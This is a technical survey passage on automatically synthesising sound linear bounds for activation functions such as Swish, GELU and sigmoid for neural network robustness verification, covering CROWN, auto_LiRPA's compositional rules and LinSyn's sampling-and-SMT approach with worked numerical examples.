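# Automatic synthesis of sound linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions

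## Linear bounds on activation functions and why verifiers need them

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about everything a network can output over a set of inputs. A proof covers infinitely many inputs, whereas testing covers only the ones somebody tried. Verifiers that can handle large networks mostly work by replacing each curved function in the network with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below. For years, experts derived these lines by hand for each function and proved them valid. Automatic synthesis of linear bounds aims to have a program produce them from the function's formula alone, with the same guarantee of validity.

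Layer $k$ of a feed-forward network takes the list of numbers $n_{k-1}$ from the layer before, forms weighted sums $z_k = W_k n_{k-1} + b_k$, and applies an activation function $f$ elementwise, meaning to each sum separately, so that $n_k = f(z_k)$. A neuron is one such sum together with its activation. The last layer usually has no activation function. In a classifier, its weighted sums are the class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Without $f$, the network would be a single linear map and verification would be easy.

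Verifiers usually check robustness, which means that changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most $\epsilon$ never makes another class win. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) used $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is eight steps on the grey scale. Exact verification is slow. The problem is NP-complete for networks with the common activation ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) noted that the exact solver Reluplex could need several hours for a network of 300 neurons with five inputs. Scalable verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the others. If the bound is above zero, the network is robust for that image. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be robust or the bound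 may be too loose.

### Back-substitution

Back-substitution turns linear bounds on single neurons into a bound on the network's output. To find an upper bound on a weighted sum of the outputs, the verifier works backward through the network. At a layer's weighted sums, it substitutes the definition of $z_k$, which is exact. At an activation, it approximates $f(z)$ with the upper line if the neuron's accumulated coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative, since multiplying by a negative number turns a lower bound into an upper one. Each replacement never lowers the expression, so the verifier reaches the input with a linear expression that is at least as large as the original weighted sum for every allowed input. It maximizes this expression by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger contribution. For a lower bound, the choices of line and endpoint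 are reversed.

*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) explains that verifiers limit themselves to two lines per neuron because back-substitution then gives the same bound as a general linear-programming solver under mild conditions, and does so much faster. Several line segments per side would follow the curve more closely, but *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) describes the single pair as the most efficient and most widely adopted choice. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026), one refinement of this analysis underlies the top two tools in the past two editions of VNN-COMP, the field's annual contest.

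A network with two hidden neurons is enough to see the mechanics. Let the input $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$, let the hidden sums be $z_1 = 2x + 1$ and $z_2 = 2x - 1$, and let the output be

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + 0.5 .$$

If $y$ is the correct class's score minus its rival's, the verifier must prove that $y > 0$. The true range of $y$ is $[0.5, 2.5]$, so the classification never changes.

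The range of values that a neuron's sum can take is its pre-activation interval $[l, u]$. Here $z_1$ lies in $[-1, 3]$ and $z_2$ in $[-3, 1]$. In a deeper network the verifier obtains these intervals by running back-substitution on each earlier layer first, which is why the cost grows with the square of the number of layers. To bound $y$ from below it needs a lower line for the first neuron, whose coefficient is $+1$, and an upper line for the second, whose coefficient is $-1$. The line $z_1$ itself never exceeds $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)$. For the second neuron, the straight line through the two endpoints of the graph, $0.25 z_2 + 0.75$, lies on or above the function. Substituting both gives

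$$y \;\ge\; (2x + 1) - 0.25(2x - 1) - 0.75 + 0.5 \;=\; 1.5x + 1 ,$$

and at $x = -1$ this falls to $-0.5$. The attempt fails, although the property is true. An upper bound on $y$ would call for the opposite pair, an upper line for the first neuron and a lower line for the second. Verifiers need both bounds on hidden neurons to get the intervals for the next layer, so each neuron has to come with both lines.

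Each line is also guaranteed to hold only on the interval it was computed for. The endpoint line of the first neuron is $0.75z + 0.75$, valid on $[-1, 3]$. If it were used by mistake for the second neuron, it would equal $-1.5$ at $z = -3$, where ReLU is 0, so it would not be an upper bound there. Back-substitution would then give $y \ge 1$, which is false because $y = 0.5$ at $x = -1$. Validity takes priority over everything else in this subject because one bad line in one neuron can invalidate the whole certificate.

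### Soundness, area and the offset of a line

The formal requirement on a pair of lines is that

$$a_l x + b_l \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; a_u x + b_u \qquad \text{for all } x \in [l, u].$$

A pair that satisfies this condition is sound. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues stated the condition for general activation functions and proved that choosing any sound pair for each neuron yields valid output bounds. To keep their formulas short, they assumed that the lines have non-negative slopes, and they remarked that extending the formulas to negative slopes is easy.

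Soundness alone is cheap, since a line far above the curve is sound as well. Verifiers also want the lines tight, and the usual measure is the area between them:

$$\int_l^u (a_u x + b_u) - (a_l x + b_l)\, dx \;=\; (a_u - a_l)\,\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2} + (b_u - b_l)(u - l).$$

The area between the upper and lower lines equals the width of the interval times the gap between the lines at its midpoint, which later yields a test for optimal lines. This formula does not depend on the activation function, so the upper line can be chosen without regard to the lower one, and for a given interval the objective is linear in the unknown coefficients.

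Area is a stand-in for what the verifier really wants, a narrow range at the network's output. Paulsen and Wang say openly that the ideal measure would involve every neuron at once and is impractical to compute, so common practice settles for a local one. The stand-in can mislead, as the small network shows. The line $0.25 z_1$ is another sound lower line for the first neuron. It is a much worse one by area: together with the upper line it encloses 5 units, against 2 for the pair that uses $z_1$. Yet substituting it gives

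$$y \;\ge\; 0.25(2x + 1) - 0.25(2x - 1) - 0.75 + 0.5 \;=\; 0.25 ,$$

and the property is proved. The terms in $x$ cancel, because the two neurons now err in step with each other. Kern and colleagues make the same point in general terms: lines that are optimal neuron by neuron may not give the tightest bound on the output. The smallest area remains a sensible place to start, and most of the methods for general functions aim at it.

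Whatever slope a method prefers, soundness fixes the rest. A line $mx + b$ lies above $f$ on the interval exactly when $b \ge f(x) - mx$ at every point, so the lowest sound upper line with slope $m$ has the offset

$$b(m) = \max_{x \in [l, u]} \; f(x) - mx .$$

For the lower line, the offset is the minimum instead. The slope can be chosen freely, and this identity then determines the offset, so ensuring soundness is a global maximization problem in one variable. A method that reliably solves this problem for $f$ can bound $f$ with a line of any slope.

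The maximum is hard to compute because it must be global. A program can evaluate $f(x) - mx$ at a thousand points and keep the largest value, but that value can't exceed the true maximum, so any error makes the bound unsound. Lower bounds have the same problem. For example, the best horizontal lower bound for $x/(1 + e^{-x})$ on $[-4, 4]$ is the function's minimum, about $-0.278$, near $x = -1.28$. Sampling at the whole numbers gives a minimum of about $-0.269$, at $x = -1$, so a line at that height cuts through the curve. A finer grid reduces the error, but sampled values alone can't show how far the function dips between neighbouring points. To guarantee a sound bound, the program needs some further fact about the function, such as a limit on how fast it can change or a list of all the places where a maximum can occur.

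### How experts solved it for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh

For the hand-derived bounds, that further fact comes from the shape of the curve. These bounds use the chord, which joins the endpoints of the graph over $[l, u]$, and the tangent, which touches the graph at one point. Where a function is concave (bending downward), every chord lies below it and every tangent lies above it. Where it is convex, the reverse is true.

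ReLU is the easy case. If the interval $[l, u]$ lies on one side of zero, the function is a straight line there and both bounds are exact. If $l < 0 < u$, the upper line is the chord, $\frac{u}{u-l}(x - l)$, and the lower line can be $ax$ for any $a$ between 0 and 1. The area between $ax$ and the function is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a)u^2 + \frac{1}{2}a l^2$. This area is linear in $a$, so it is smallest at $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. Zhang and colleagues adopted the resulting rule, which sets $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $a = 0$ otherwise.

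Sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and tanh are S-shaped, convex to the left of zero and concave to the right. On an interval to the right of zero, the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line. These roles swap on an interval to the left of zero. If the interval contains zero in its interior, the chord may cross the curve. On $[-2, 2]$, for example, the chord of the sigmoid is above the curve on the left half and below it on the right half, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Experts instead start the upper line at the left endpoint and tilt it until it just touches the curve on the concave side. For $[-2, 2]$, it touches near $x = 0.92$ and has a slope of about 0.204. The lower line starts at the right endpoint and touches the curve on the convex side. No algebraic formula gives the touching point, so implementations find it by binary search.

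This rule has an exception when the interval reaches only a little way past zero. The touching point would then fall beyond $u$, so the chord lies above the whole curve and is the better upper line. Zhang and colleagues put this case in a footnote to their table of formulas. LeCates and Wu write that on a straddling interval the chord crosses the curve and cannot serve as a sound bound, which is true for $[-2, 2]$ but not for every such interval. Details like this make deriving bounds by hand slow, and even experts' bounds can be looser than necessary. Paulsen and Wang cite one later work that nearly tripled the precision of the earlier sigmoid and tanh bounds just by making the lines tighter.

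### The functions that prompted automation

Meanwhile, network designers kept inventing activation functions. *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) catalogues 400 of them, some with formulas as complicated as a sigmoid applied to a fraction with nested absolute values in its numerator and denominator. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) used an automated search to find new ones. The best was Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$, and they stressed that replacing ReLU with it takes one line of code. Sound bounds for Swish took much longer. According to Kern and colleagues, Swish or its variants appear in LLaMA and several YOLO object detectors, and GELU appears in GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers.

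Six functions recur in the experiments on automatic bounds. In the table, $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and Swish has $\beta = 1$.

| Function | Definition | Where it rises and falls | Where its curvature changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ | falls to −0.28 near x = −1.28, then rises | −2.40 and 2.40 |
| GELU | $x \cdot \Phi(x)$ | falls to −0.17 near x = −0.75, then rises | −1.41 and 1.41 |
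| Mish | $x \cdot \tanh(\ln(1 + e^x))$ | falls to −0.31 near x = −1.19, then rises | −2.26 and 1.49 |
| LiSHT | $x \cdot \tanh(x)$ | falls to 0 at x = 0, then rises | −1.20 and 1.20 |
| AtanSq | $\arctan(x)^2 - x$ | falls everywhere | −0.77 and 0.77 |
| Log-log | $1 - \exp(-\exp(x))$ | rises everywhere, from 0 to 1 | 0 |

Paulsen and Wang's definitions of log-log and GELU need care. They print log-log as $1 - e^{e^{-x}}$, which is negative for every $x$ and so cannot be the function they describe, whose values lie between 0 and 1. They define GELU as $0.5x\,(1 + \tanh[\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(x + 0.044715x^3)])$, which is a common approximation of $x \cdot \Phi(x)$, so a proof that a line bounds one of the two does not automatically cover the other.

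The last column explains much of the difficulty. Log-log is S-shaped like the sigmoid, and an expert could bound it with the same chords and tangents. The other five are convex in the middle and concave on both sides. When a function has one convex and one concave region, the endpoints of an interval can lie in them in three ways, which are the three cases of the sigmoid rule. A third region raises the number to six, several of which split further depending on where a tangent touches, and the boundaries between regions differ from function to function. AtanSq also needs the negative slopes that the 2018 formulas left out, because it decreases everywhere.

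A patient expert could derive linear bounds by hand, but each new function would need its own case analysis and proof. According to Paulsen and Wang, by early 2022 experts had done this work for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, the exponential and a few two-input functions inside LSTM networks. The only tool Paulsen and Wang knew of that could accept a function like GELU was auto_LiRPA, which splits a formula into elementary operations and bounds each one separately.

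## Bounds composed from elementary operations: CROWN and auto_LiRPA, 2018 to 2020

Zhang and colleagues presented their 2018 framework, CROWN, as a method for "general activation functions". CROWN treats every activation function alike, but it must be given two bounding lines for each neuron. The paper states that the method applies "as long as one can identify two linear functions" that bound the activation. It supplies these lines for ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan, and adds that a similar procedure would give them for leaky ReLU, ELU and softplus.

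That procedure sorts the neurons by the signs of $l$ and $u$, which helps little with Swish because its curvature does not change sign at zero. CROWN works with any other way of sorting, but the user has to find one and prove the new formulas.

Deriving the lines on paper took the most effort, and computing with them was fast. On a three-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, finding the largest pixel change that CROWN could certify took an average of 1.37 seconds per image with ReLU and just under 1.8 seconds with each of the other three functions.

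By 2020, researchers had extended linear bounds to residual, graph convolutional and recurrent networks and to Transformers, but each extension used separate code that worked for only one architecture. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), Xu, Shi and colleagues compared this to programming each new network's gradients by hand before automatic differentiation. Their library, auto_LiRPA (short for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis), computes bounds for a network from its ordinary PyTorch code.

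auto_LiRPA can also bound new activation functions built from operations it already has rules for. For example, it has rules for the sigmoid and for multiplication, so it can bound Swish, $x \cdot \sigma(x)$, without a separate analysis of that function. Paulsen and Wang point out that auto_LiRPA was not designed for this purpose.

### One rule per operation

auto_LiRPA represents the network as a graph. Each node is either an input, such as the image or a weight matrix, or an operation on the values of earlier nodes. Every type of operation has a bounding rule, which Xu and colleagues call an oracle function, and most rules fall into one of three types:

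- An affine operation, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, needs no approximation. The rule passes the coefficients through exactly.
- A nonlinear function of one value, such as the sigmoid or the exponential, needs an upper and a lower line over the range of that value.
- A nonlinear function of two values, such as a product, needs an upper and a lower plane, $\alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$, over the rectangle formed by the two ranges.

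Other operations reduce to these. A matrix product is a set of products followed by sums. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found it tricky to bound $x/y$ directly, so they bounded the reciprocal $1/y$ and then its product with $x$.

The algorithm that combines the rules is back-substitution on a graph. Write $h_i(x)$ for the value of node $i$ when the network's input is $x$, and $h_o$ for the output. For the lower bound, the algorithm maintains an inequality of the form

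$$\sum_i A_i\, h_i(x) + d \;\le\; h_o(x) \qquad \text{for every allowed } x.$$

At the start, the output has coefficient 1 and all other coefficients are zero, so the two sides are equal. The algorithm then picks an operation, uses its rule to replace the term $A_i h_i(x)$ with a linear expression in the operation's inputs, and adds the new coefficients to those already stored. It repeats this until only the network's inputs have nonzero coefficients. A second set of coefficients gives the upper bound.

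The order of the replacements matters when one value feeds several operations, as $x$ does in Swish. For each value, the algorithm counts the unprocessed operations that use it, and processes the value only when the count reaches zero. By then it has added together the contributions from all the value's uses, and opposite ones have cancelled. Linear bounds therefore give exactly 0 for $x - x$, whereas interval arithmetic, which tracks only ranges, gives $[-2, 2]$ for $x$ in $[-1, 1]$.

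As in ordinary back-substitution, each replacement by a sound rule keeps the inequality true. Xu and colleagues show by induction that the algorithm visits every operation exactly once, and when it ends the inequality bounds the output by a linear function of the inputs alone. The argument does not depend on which operations occur or how the network combines them. If every rule is sound on its input range, every composition is sound, so Swish needs no separate proof.

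The ranges must also be correct. auto_LiRPA can compute them as CROWN does, with a separate backward pass for each intermediate value, but this takes a lot of computation in a large graph. Interval bound propagation takes less, because it pushes ranges forward through the network one operation at a time, but it gives loose bounds on the final output. For a small ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers, Xu and colleagues obtain an output range of −56 to 32 from intervals and −42 to about 24.3 from the backward pass. They therefore also combine the two methods, using intervals for the intermediate ranges and linear bounds for the output.

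Users of auto_LiRPA write very little code if the library supports every operation in their network. In the quick-start guide, the user wraps the model in a class called `BoundedModule`, attaches the allowed perturbation to the input and calls `compute_bounds`. Of the eight implementations Xu and colleagues compared, only theirs let a user get bounds from existing model code without converting or reimplementing anything. They marked CROWN as general in its activation functions but not automatic.

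According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* page, adding an unsupported operation requires the user to write a PyTorch function that performs the computation and can be recognized when the library parses the network, a module that calls it, and a `Bound` class registered under the operation's name. The `Bound` class contains all the bounding mathematics and must return valid bounds for whatever range it receives. The page describes no step that checks these bounds, so their soundness depends on the user writing the class correctly. GELU's tanh approximation doesn't need a custom rule because it splits into powers, sums, a tanh and a product. The exact form does need one because it contains $\Phi$, which no finite combination of those operations can express.

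### Swish on [−1.5, 5.5]

Paulsen and Wang use Swish on the interval $[-1.5, 5.5]$ to show what composition produces. The graph has an input $x$, a sigmoid node $z = \sigma(x)$ and a product node $xz$. The sigmoid rule gives

$$0.11x + 0.35 \;\le\; z \;\le\; 0.22x + 0.51 .$$

The upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it again near $x = 0.71$. A lower line drawn from the right end in the same way would touch the curve near $x = -1.85$, which is outside the interval, so the lower line is the chord.

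The product rule also requires the range of $z$. The sigmoid is increasing, so its values at the two ends of the interval give the exact range, $[0.182, 0.996]$. The lines would give a looser range, since the upper line reaches about 1.73 at $x = 5.5$, while the sigmoid never exceeds 1.

For a product over a rectangle, Shi and colleagues derived the planes

$$l_z x + l_x z - l_x l_z \;\le\; xz \;\le\; u_z x + l_x z - l_x u_z ,$$

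where $[l_x, u_x]$ and $[l_z, u_z]$ are the ranges of the two factors. With the numbers for Swish, these become

$$xz \ge -1.5z + 0.182x + 0.274, \qquad xz \le -1.5z + 0.996x + 1.494 .$$

In both planes $z$ has the coefficient −1.5. Because it is negative, the lower bound needs the upper line of the sigmoid and the upper bound needs the lower line:

$$xz \;\ge\; -1.5(0.22x + 0.51) + 0.182x + 0.274 \;=\; -0.148x - 0.491,$$
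$$xz \;\le\; -1.5(0.11x + 0.35) + 0.996x + 1.494 \;=\; 0.831x + 0.969 .$$

Paulsen and Wang give the lower bound as $-0.15x - 0.495$ and the upper bound as $0.825x + 0.96$. Shortening the range of $z$ to $[0.18, 0.99]$ reproduces both bounds exactly.

All these coefficients are rounded, and the lines exactly as printed are not sound bounds. At $x = -1.5$ the sigmoid is 0.1824, but the printed upper line gives 0.18 and the printed lower line gives 0.185, so the upper line is below the lower one. The printed upper line for Swish is also slightly below the function there. To four decimals, the sigmoid lines are $0.1162x + 0.3567$ and $0.2208x + 0.5136$, and the Swish lines are $-0.1488x - 0.4968$ and $0.8216x + 0.9588$.

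Before rounding, the composed upper line is the chord joining the endpoints of the Swish graph. No sound upper line can enclose less area, because every such line must lie on or above both endpoints. Paulsen and Wang describe their own tool's upper line as slightly better than the composed one, which is possible only if the composed line they compared it with lay slightly above the chord.

The lower line is very poor. It meets the curve at $x = -1.5$ and then falls while the function rises. At $x = 5.5$ the line is at about −1.3, but Swish is 5.48 there and never drops below −0.28. The two composed lines enclose an area of about 23.8, roughly four times that of the best possible pair.

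### How composition loses track of x

Most of the damage happens in the product step. The gap between the product and its lower plane is

$$xz - (l_z x + l_x z - l_x l_z) \;=\; (x - l_x)(z - l_z),$$

which is never negative, so the plane is sound. The gap is zero where either factor is at its minimum and largest in the corner where both are at their maximum. The points that matter for Swish lie on the curve $z = \sigma(x)$, which starts in the corner where both factors are smallest and ends in the corner where both are largest. At $x = 5.5$ the gap is therefore $7 \times 0.8135$, or about 5.7. Replacing the sigmoid with its upper line costs another 1.1.

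The plane has to be this low because it must also hold at combinations of $x$ and $z$ that never occur. For example, the product is only about 1.0 at $x = 5.5$ and $z = 0.182$, but in Swish, $x = 5.5$ forces $z$ to be 0.996. The product rule uses only the ranges of the two factors, not the relation between them, so it has to cover the whole rectangle. Substituting the sigmoid's line afterwards restores part of that relation, since the terms in $x$ then combine, but the plane is already fixed by then. Paulsen and Wang therefore describe the information as partially lost.

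The upper plane escapes by luck. Its gap is $(x - l_x)(u_z - z)$, which is zero at both ends of the curve.

The choice of plane can also go wrong for this reason. A second lower plane, $u_z x + u_x z - u_x u_z$, is exact where either factor is at its maximum. For Swish on this interval, it gives the line $1.635x - 3.516$, which reduces the enclosed area from 23.8 to 19.9. But over the rectangle, both planes leave the same volume below the product, so a rule derived for products in general has no basis for preferring the second, and a criterion based on volume cannot distinguish them.

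This loss does not arise if the factors are independent variables. The gates of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, compute products such as $\sigma(x) \cdot \tanh(y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the sums computed by two different neurons. If each sum can take any value in its range regardless of the other, every point of the rectangle can occur, so the plane has to bound the product at all of them. Shi and colleagues derived their rule for a case of this kind, the products of different neurons inside a Transformer, and proved its coefficients optimal for two factors that range over a rectangle. The remaining error in the LSTM product comes from replacing the sigmoid and the tanh with lines. Real neurons are rarely fully independent, because they all depend on the same network input, but this affects any method that handles one operation at a time.

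For functions of a single variable, the loss tends to grow with the number of nonlinear operations. A toy case shows how fast. Suppose a library can multiply but has no rule for powers, and let $x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$. The product rule applied to $x \cdot x$ gives

$$-2x - 1 \;\le\; x^2 \;\le\; 1 .$$

These lines enclose an area of 4, twice the minimum of 2 that the lines 0 and 1 achieve. Both factors were exact, so the whole excess comes from ignoring that they are equal. Multiplying by $x$ once more, with the range $[-1, 1]$ that interval arithmetic gives for $x \cdot x$, yields

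$$-x - 2 \;\le\; x^3 \;\le\; 3x + 2 .$$

The area is now 8, while the best pair of lines for $x^3$ encloses 1, so one extra multiplication has raised the ratio from two to eight. The second product started from lines that were already loose, and its bounds again did not account for the relation between the factors.

Longer formulas often use $x$ several times and apply several nonlinear operations. The tanh form of GELU uses $x$ in three places and passes it through a cube, a tanh and a product. Mish uses $x$ only twice, but passes it through an exponential, a logarithm and a tanh before the multiplication. Each of these steps replaces a curve with lines, and the next step is bounded using those lines instead of the curve. Sums and multiplications by constants add no looseness because their rules are exact. Bounds tend to get looser as formulas get longer, but not always, as the upper line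 for Swish shows.

Xu and colleagues' experiments focused on architectures. Their image classifiers all used ReLU, but their language models contain products of nonlinear terms. They trained a one-layer Transformer and a one-layer LSTM to classify sentiment, without a robustness objective, and counted the test sentences whose correct predictions provably stayed the same when words were replaced with synonyms. For the Transformer, linear bounds verified 65.0% of sentences when one word could change and 38.7% when up to six could. Interval bounds verified 0.6%. For the LSTM, which repeats its gate products at each word of inputs up to 32 tokens long, linear bounds verified no sentences. Errors accumulating from word to word could explain this, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

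There are two ways to tighten a loose composed bound within auto_LiRPA's design. One is to derive a dedicated rule for the whole function, as happened later for GELU, but this again requires an expert. The other is to split the interval. The largest gap between a product and its bounding plane is the width of one factor's range times the width of the other's, so it shrinks quickly when both ranges narrow. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) later built a verifier on such splits in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, but it has to solve many subproblems for each image.

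## Sampling, fitting and checking with an SMT solver: LinSyn, early 2022

Paulsen and Wang built LinSyn to bound an activation function as a whole, without splitting it into operations. The program fits a line to a few points on the curve, then shifts the line until a solver proves that it never crosses the curve. The fit can be rough because it affects only how tight the bound is, while soundness depends only on the solver's proof.

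### Where the method came from

The fitting step comes from research on rotated images. When an image is rotated by an angle φ, each pixel's brightness depends on φ through a rotation followed by an interpolation between neighbouring pixels. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) wanted linear bounds on that brightness. They found that bounding the operations one at a time lost precision at every step, as also happens with composed bounds for Swish. Their system, DeepG, handles the whole function at once. It computes the brightness at random angles, then finds the line that stays on one side of all the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. This is a linear program (a linear objective with linear constraints), which standard software solves exactly.

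The line can still cross the curve between samples. DeepG therefore uses a limit on the function's gradient to bound how far the line can cross the curve, and shifts the line by that amount. In one example, five samples between 0 and π/4 gave the lower line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which DeepG then lowered by 0.10. Balunović and colleagues proved that, with high probability, enough samples bring the enclosed area as close to the minimum as the shift's tolerance allows. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in either direction, DeepG certified 87.8% of images, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. State-of-the-art methods for such transformations still compute linear bounds, according to *Certified geometric robustness* (2026).

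Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to the products σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y inside an LSTM, where the bounds are planes. They fitted each plane to 100 random samples and computed the shift exactly. The gap between a plane and a smooth function over a rectangle is largest either at a corner or at a point where the relevant derivatives are zero. For these two products, such points can be found by solving polynomial equations of degree at most four, so a program can list every candidate point and pick the one with the largest gap. But someone had to derive the equations by hand, and they apply only to these two products.

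The idea of checking a bound and moving it after a failure comes from *DiffRNN*, in which Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) tried to prove that two nearly identical recurrent networks always give nearly the same output. For LSTMs, they used a global optimizer, rather than fitted planes, to estimate the largest and smallest difference between paired values in the two networks, then checked the estimates with the SMT solver dReal. After each failure, their program widened the range by 0.01 and tried again. On LSTMs trained on MNIST, the ranges grew loose after two steps of the input sequence, dReal handled them poorly, and the tool verified none of the cases. dReal is much better suited to activation functions, which have one variable, than to those queries, which had up to four.

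Paulsen and Wang regard the earlier sampling methods as special cases of theirs, because each targeted a fixed function. LinSyn needs only a definition of the function and an interval.

### Fitting a line to samples

In principle, a solver could find the best sound line in one step by minimizing the area subject to the soundness condition. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) presents methods for solving problems of this kind, where some variables must be chosen so that a condition holds for all values of the others. But Paulsen and Wang found one-step optimization very slow, and a verifier has to bound thousands of neurons for each image, so they split the job into a fast fit and a separate proof.

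For the upper line $c_1 x + c_2$ over $[l, u]$, the fit solves this linear program:

$$\text{minimize}\quad c_1\,\frac{u^2 - l^2}{2} + c_2\,(u - l) \qquad \text{subject to}\quad c_1 s + c_2 \ge f(s)\ \text{ for every sample } s .$$

The objective is the area under the line. Minimizing it also minimizes the area between the line and the function, because the area under the function does not depend on $c_1$ or $c_2$. DeepG uses samples for both the objective and the constraints, while LinSyn computes the objective exactly and samples only the constraints. LinSyn's samples are evenly spaced instead of random. The method for the lower line is symmetric, so explaining the upper line is enough.

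Paulsen and Wang illustrate the fit with the sigmoid on $[-1, 3.5]$ and samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The sigmoid's values there are 0.2689, 0.5622, 0.8176 and 0.9399, so the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize}\quad & 5.625\,c_1 + 4.5\,c_2 \\
\text{subject to}\quad & -c_1 + c_2 \ge 0.2689, \qquad 0.25\,c_1 + c_2 \ge 0.5622, \\
& 1.5\,c_1 + c_2 \ge 0.8176, \qquad 2.75\,c_1 + c_2 \ge 0.9399 .
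\end{aligned}$$

The objective equals $4.5\,(1.25\,c_1 + c_2)$, which is the width of the interval times the height of the line at the midpoint, 1.25. The program therefore looks for the line that is lowest at the midpoint without passing below any sample. The four samples bend downward from left to right, so the answer is the line through the two samples on either side of the midpoint:

$$0.2043\,x + 0.5111 .$$

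The published version of this example contains two mistakes. Paulsen and Wang print the objective as $6.625\,c_1 + 4.5\,c_2$, adding the two squared endpoints where the integral subtracts them. They also give the solution as $0.104x + 0.649$, which violates a constraint because its value at $x = 1.5$ is 0.805, below the sample value of 0.818. The first mistake doesn't explain the second, because minimizing either the printed or the correct objective gives $0.2043x + 0.5111$.

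The correct line touches the curve at 0.25 and 1.5, and between those points the sigmoid rises above it. The worst violation is 0.0160, at $x \approx 0.914$. Raising the line by that amount gives the sound bound

$$0.2043\,x + 0.5271 ,$$

which is the tangent to the sigmoid at $x \approx 0.914$.

Shifting the line corrects its offset but not its slope. The best upper line on this interval is the tangent at the midpoint, $0.1731x + 0.5609$. The area between the shifted line and the curve is about 8% larger than for the best line, and further shifting cannot fix this. Adding samples reduces the excess quickly. Halving the spacing changes the fitted slope to 0.1789, reduces the required shift from 0.0160 to 0.0046, and lowers the excess area to about 0.3%.

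For Swish on $[-1.5, 5.5]$, the lower line with the smallest area between it and the curve is about $1.063x - 0.370$. LinSyn approximates this line because it samples $x \cdot \sigma(x)$ directly. The composed lower line was $-0.149x - 0.497$, whose slope has the wrong sign.

### Estimating the shift

In the sigmoid example, calculus gives the size of the shift. LinSyn has to find it for functions nobody has analysed. Let

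$$v(x) = c_1 x + c_2 - f(x)$$

be the height of the fitted line above the function. Wherever $v$ is negative, the line is too low. If $v_l$ is at or below the minimum of $v$ over the interval, adding $-v_l$ to the offset makes the line sound. LinSyn looks for $v_l$ as follows:

1. It evaluates $v$ at evenly spaced points and keeps the point with the lowest value.
2. From there it runs L-BFGS-B, a standard optimizer that follows the derivative downhill and stays inside given limits. The value it reaches is the first estimate of $v_l$.
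3. It subtracts a margin of $10^{-6} + 2\delta$ from the estimate, where δ is a tolerance used by dReal.
4. It queries dReal on whether $v(x) - v_l \ge 0$ throughout the interval. If dReal proves this, LinSyn adds $-v_l$ to the offset and returns the line.
5. Otherwise it subtracts another $10^{-6}$ from $v_l$ and goes back to step 4.

Paulsen and Wang set δ to $10^{-7}$, so the margin is $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. L-BFGS-B usually comes within $10^{-8}$ of the true minimum, and the margin is then large enough for the first query to succeed. The margin barely loosens the bound. For the sigmoid, the final offset is 0.527072 instead of 0.527071.

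But L-BFGS-B is a local method, so it can stop at a local minimum that isn't the global one. Paulsen and Wang argue that this should be rare because activation functions usually have few local minima, so $v$ should have few as well. Their argument is weakened by the fact that subtracting a curve from a sloping line can create minima that the curve doesn't have. The sigmoid always rises, yet in the example above $v$ has two local minima, the global one of −0.0160 at $x \approx 0.914$ and another of 0.0378 at the left endpoint.

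An optimizer that started between −1 and about −0.914 would converge to the left endpoint and return 0.0378. LinSyn would then lower the line by nearly that much instead of raising it by the 0.0160 needed. The line would be too low by about 0.0538, and the loop would raise it in steps of $10^{-6}$, so dReal would reject the bound roughly 53,800 times before accepting it. A poor local minimum therefore makes the procedure slower, but the final line is still sound and, apart from the last step, loses hardly any tightness.

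Step 1 is meant to prevent this. Even with a modest number of sample points, the lowest one in the example lies well inside the correct dip. Paulsen and Wang report that the whole process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines, so an ordinary case can't involve thousands of failed queries. The loop is still crude. When a query fails, dReal returns a small region that may contain a violation, but LinSyn doesn't use it and takes another fixed step. Restarting the optimizer from that region would probably close most of a large gap at once.

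### What an answer from dReal means

An SMT solver normally looks for a solution to a formula, so LinSyn negates the condition to be proved and uses dReal to search for an $x$ in $[l, u]$ with $v(x) - v_l < 0$. If no such $x$ exists, the shifted line is sound.

No program can answer every question of this kind exactly. Formulas over the real numbers that contain the sine function, for instance, are undecidable in general. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, avoided the obstacle by relaxing the question. They weaken a formula by letting each of its numerical conditions fail by up to δ, so that $x = 0$ becomes $|x| \le \delta$. A solver that meets their requirement, which they call δ-completeness, gives one of two answers:

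- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the weakened formula has a solution.

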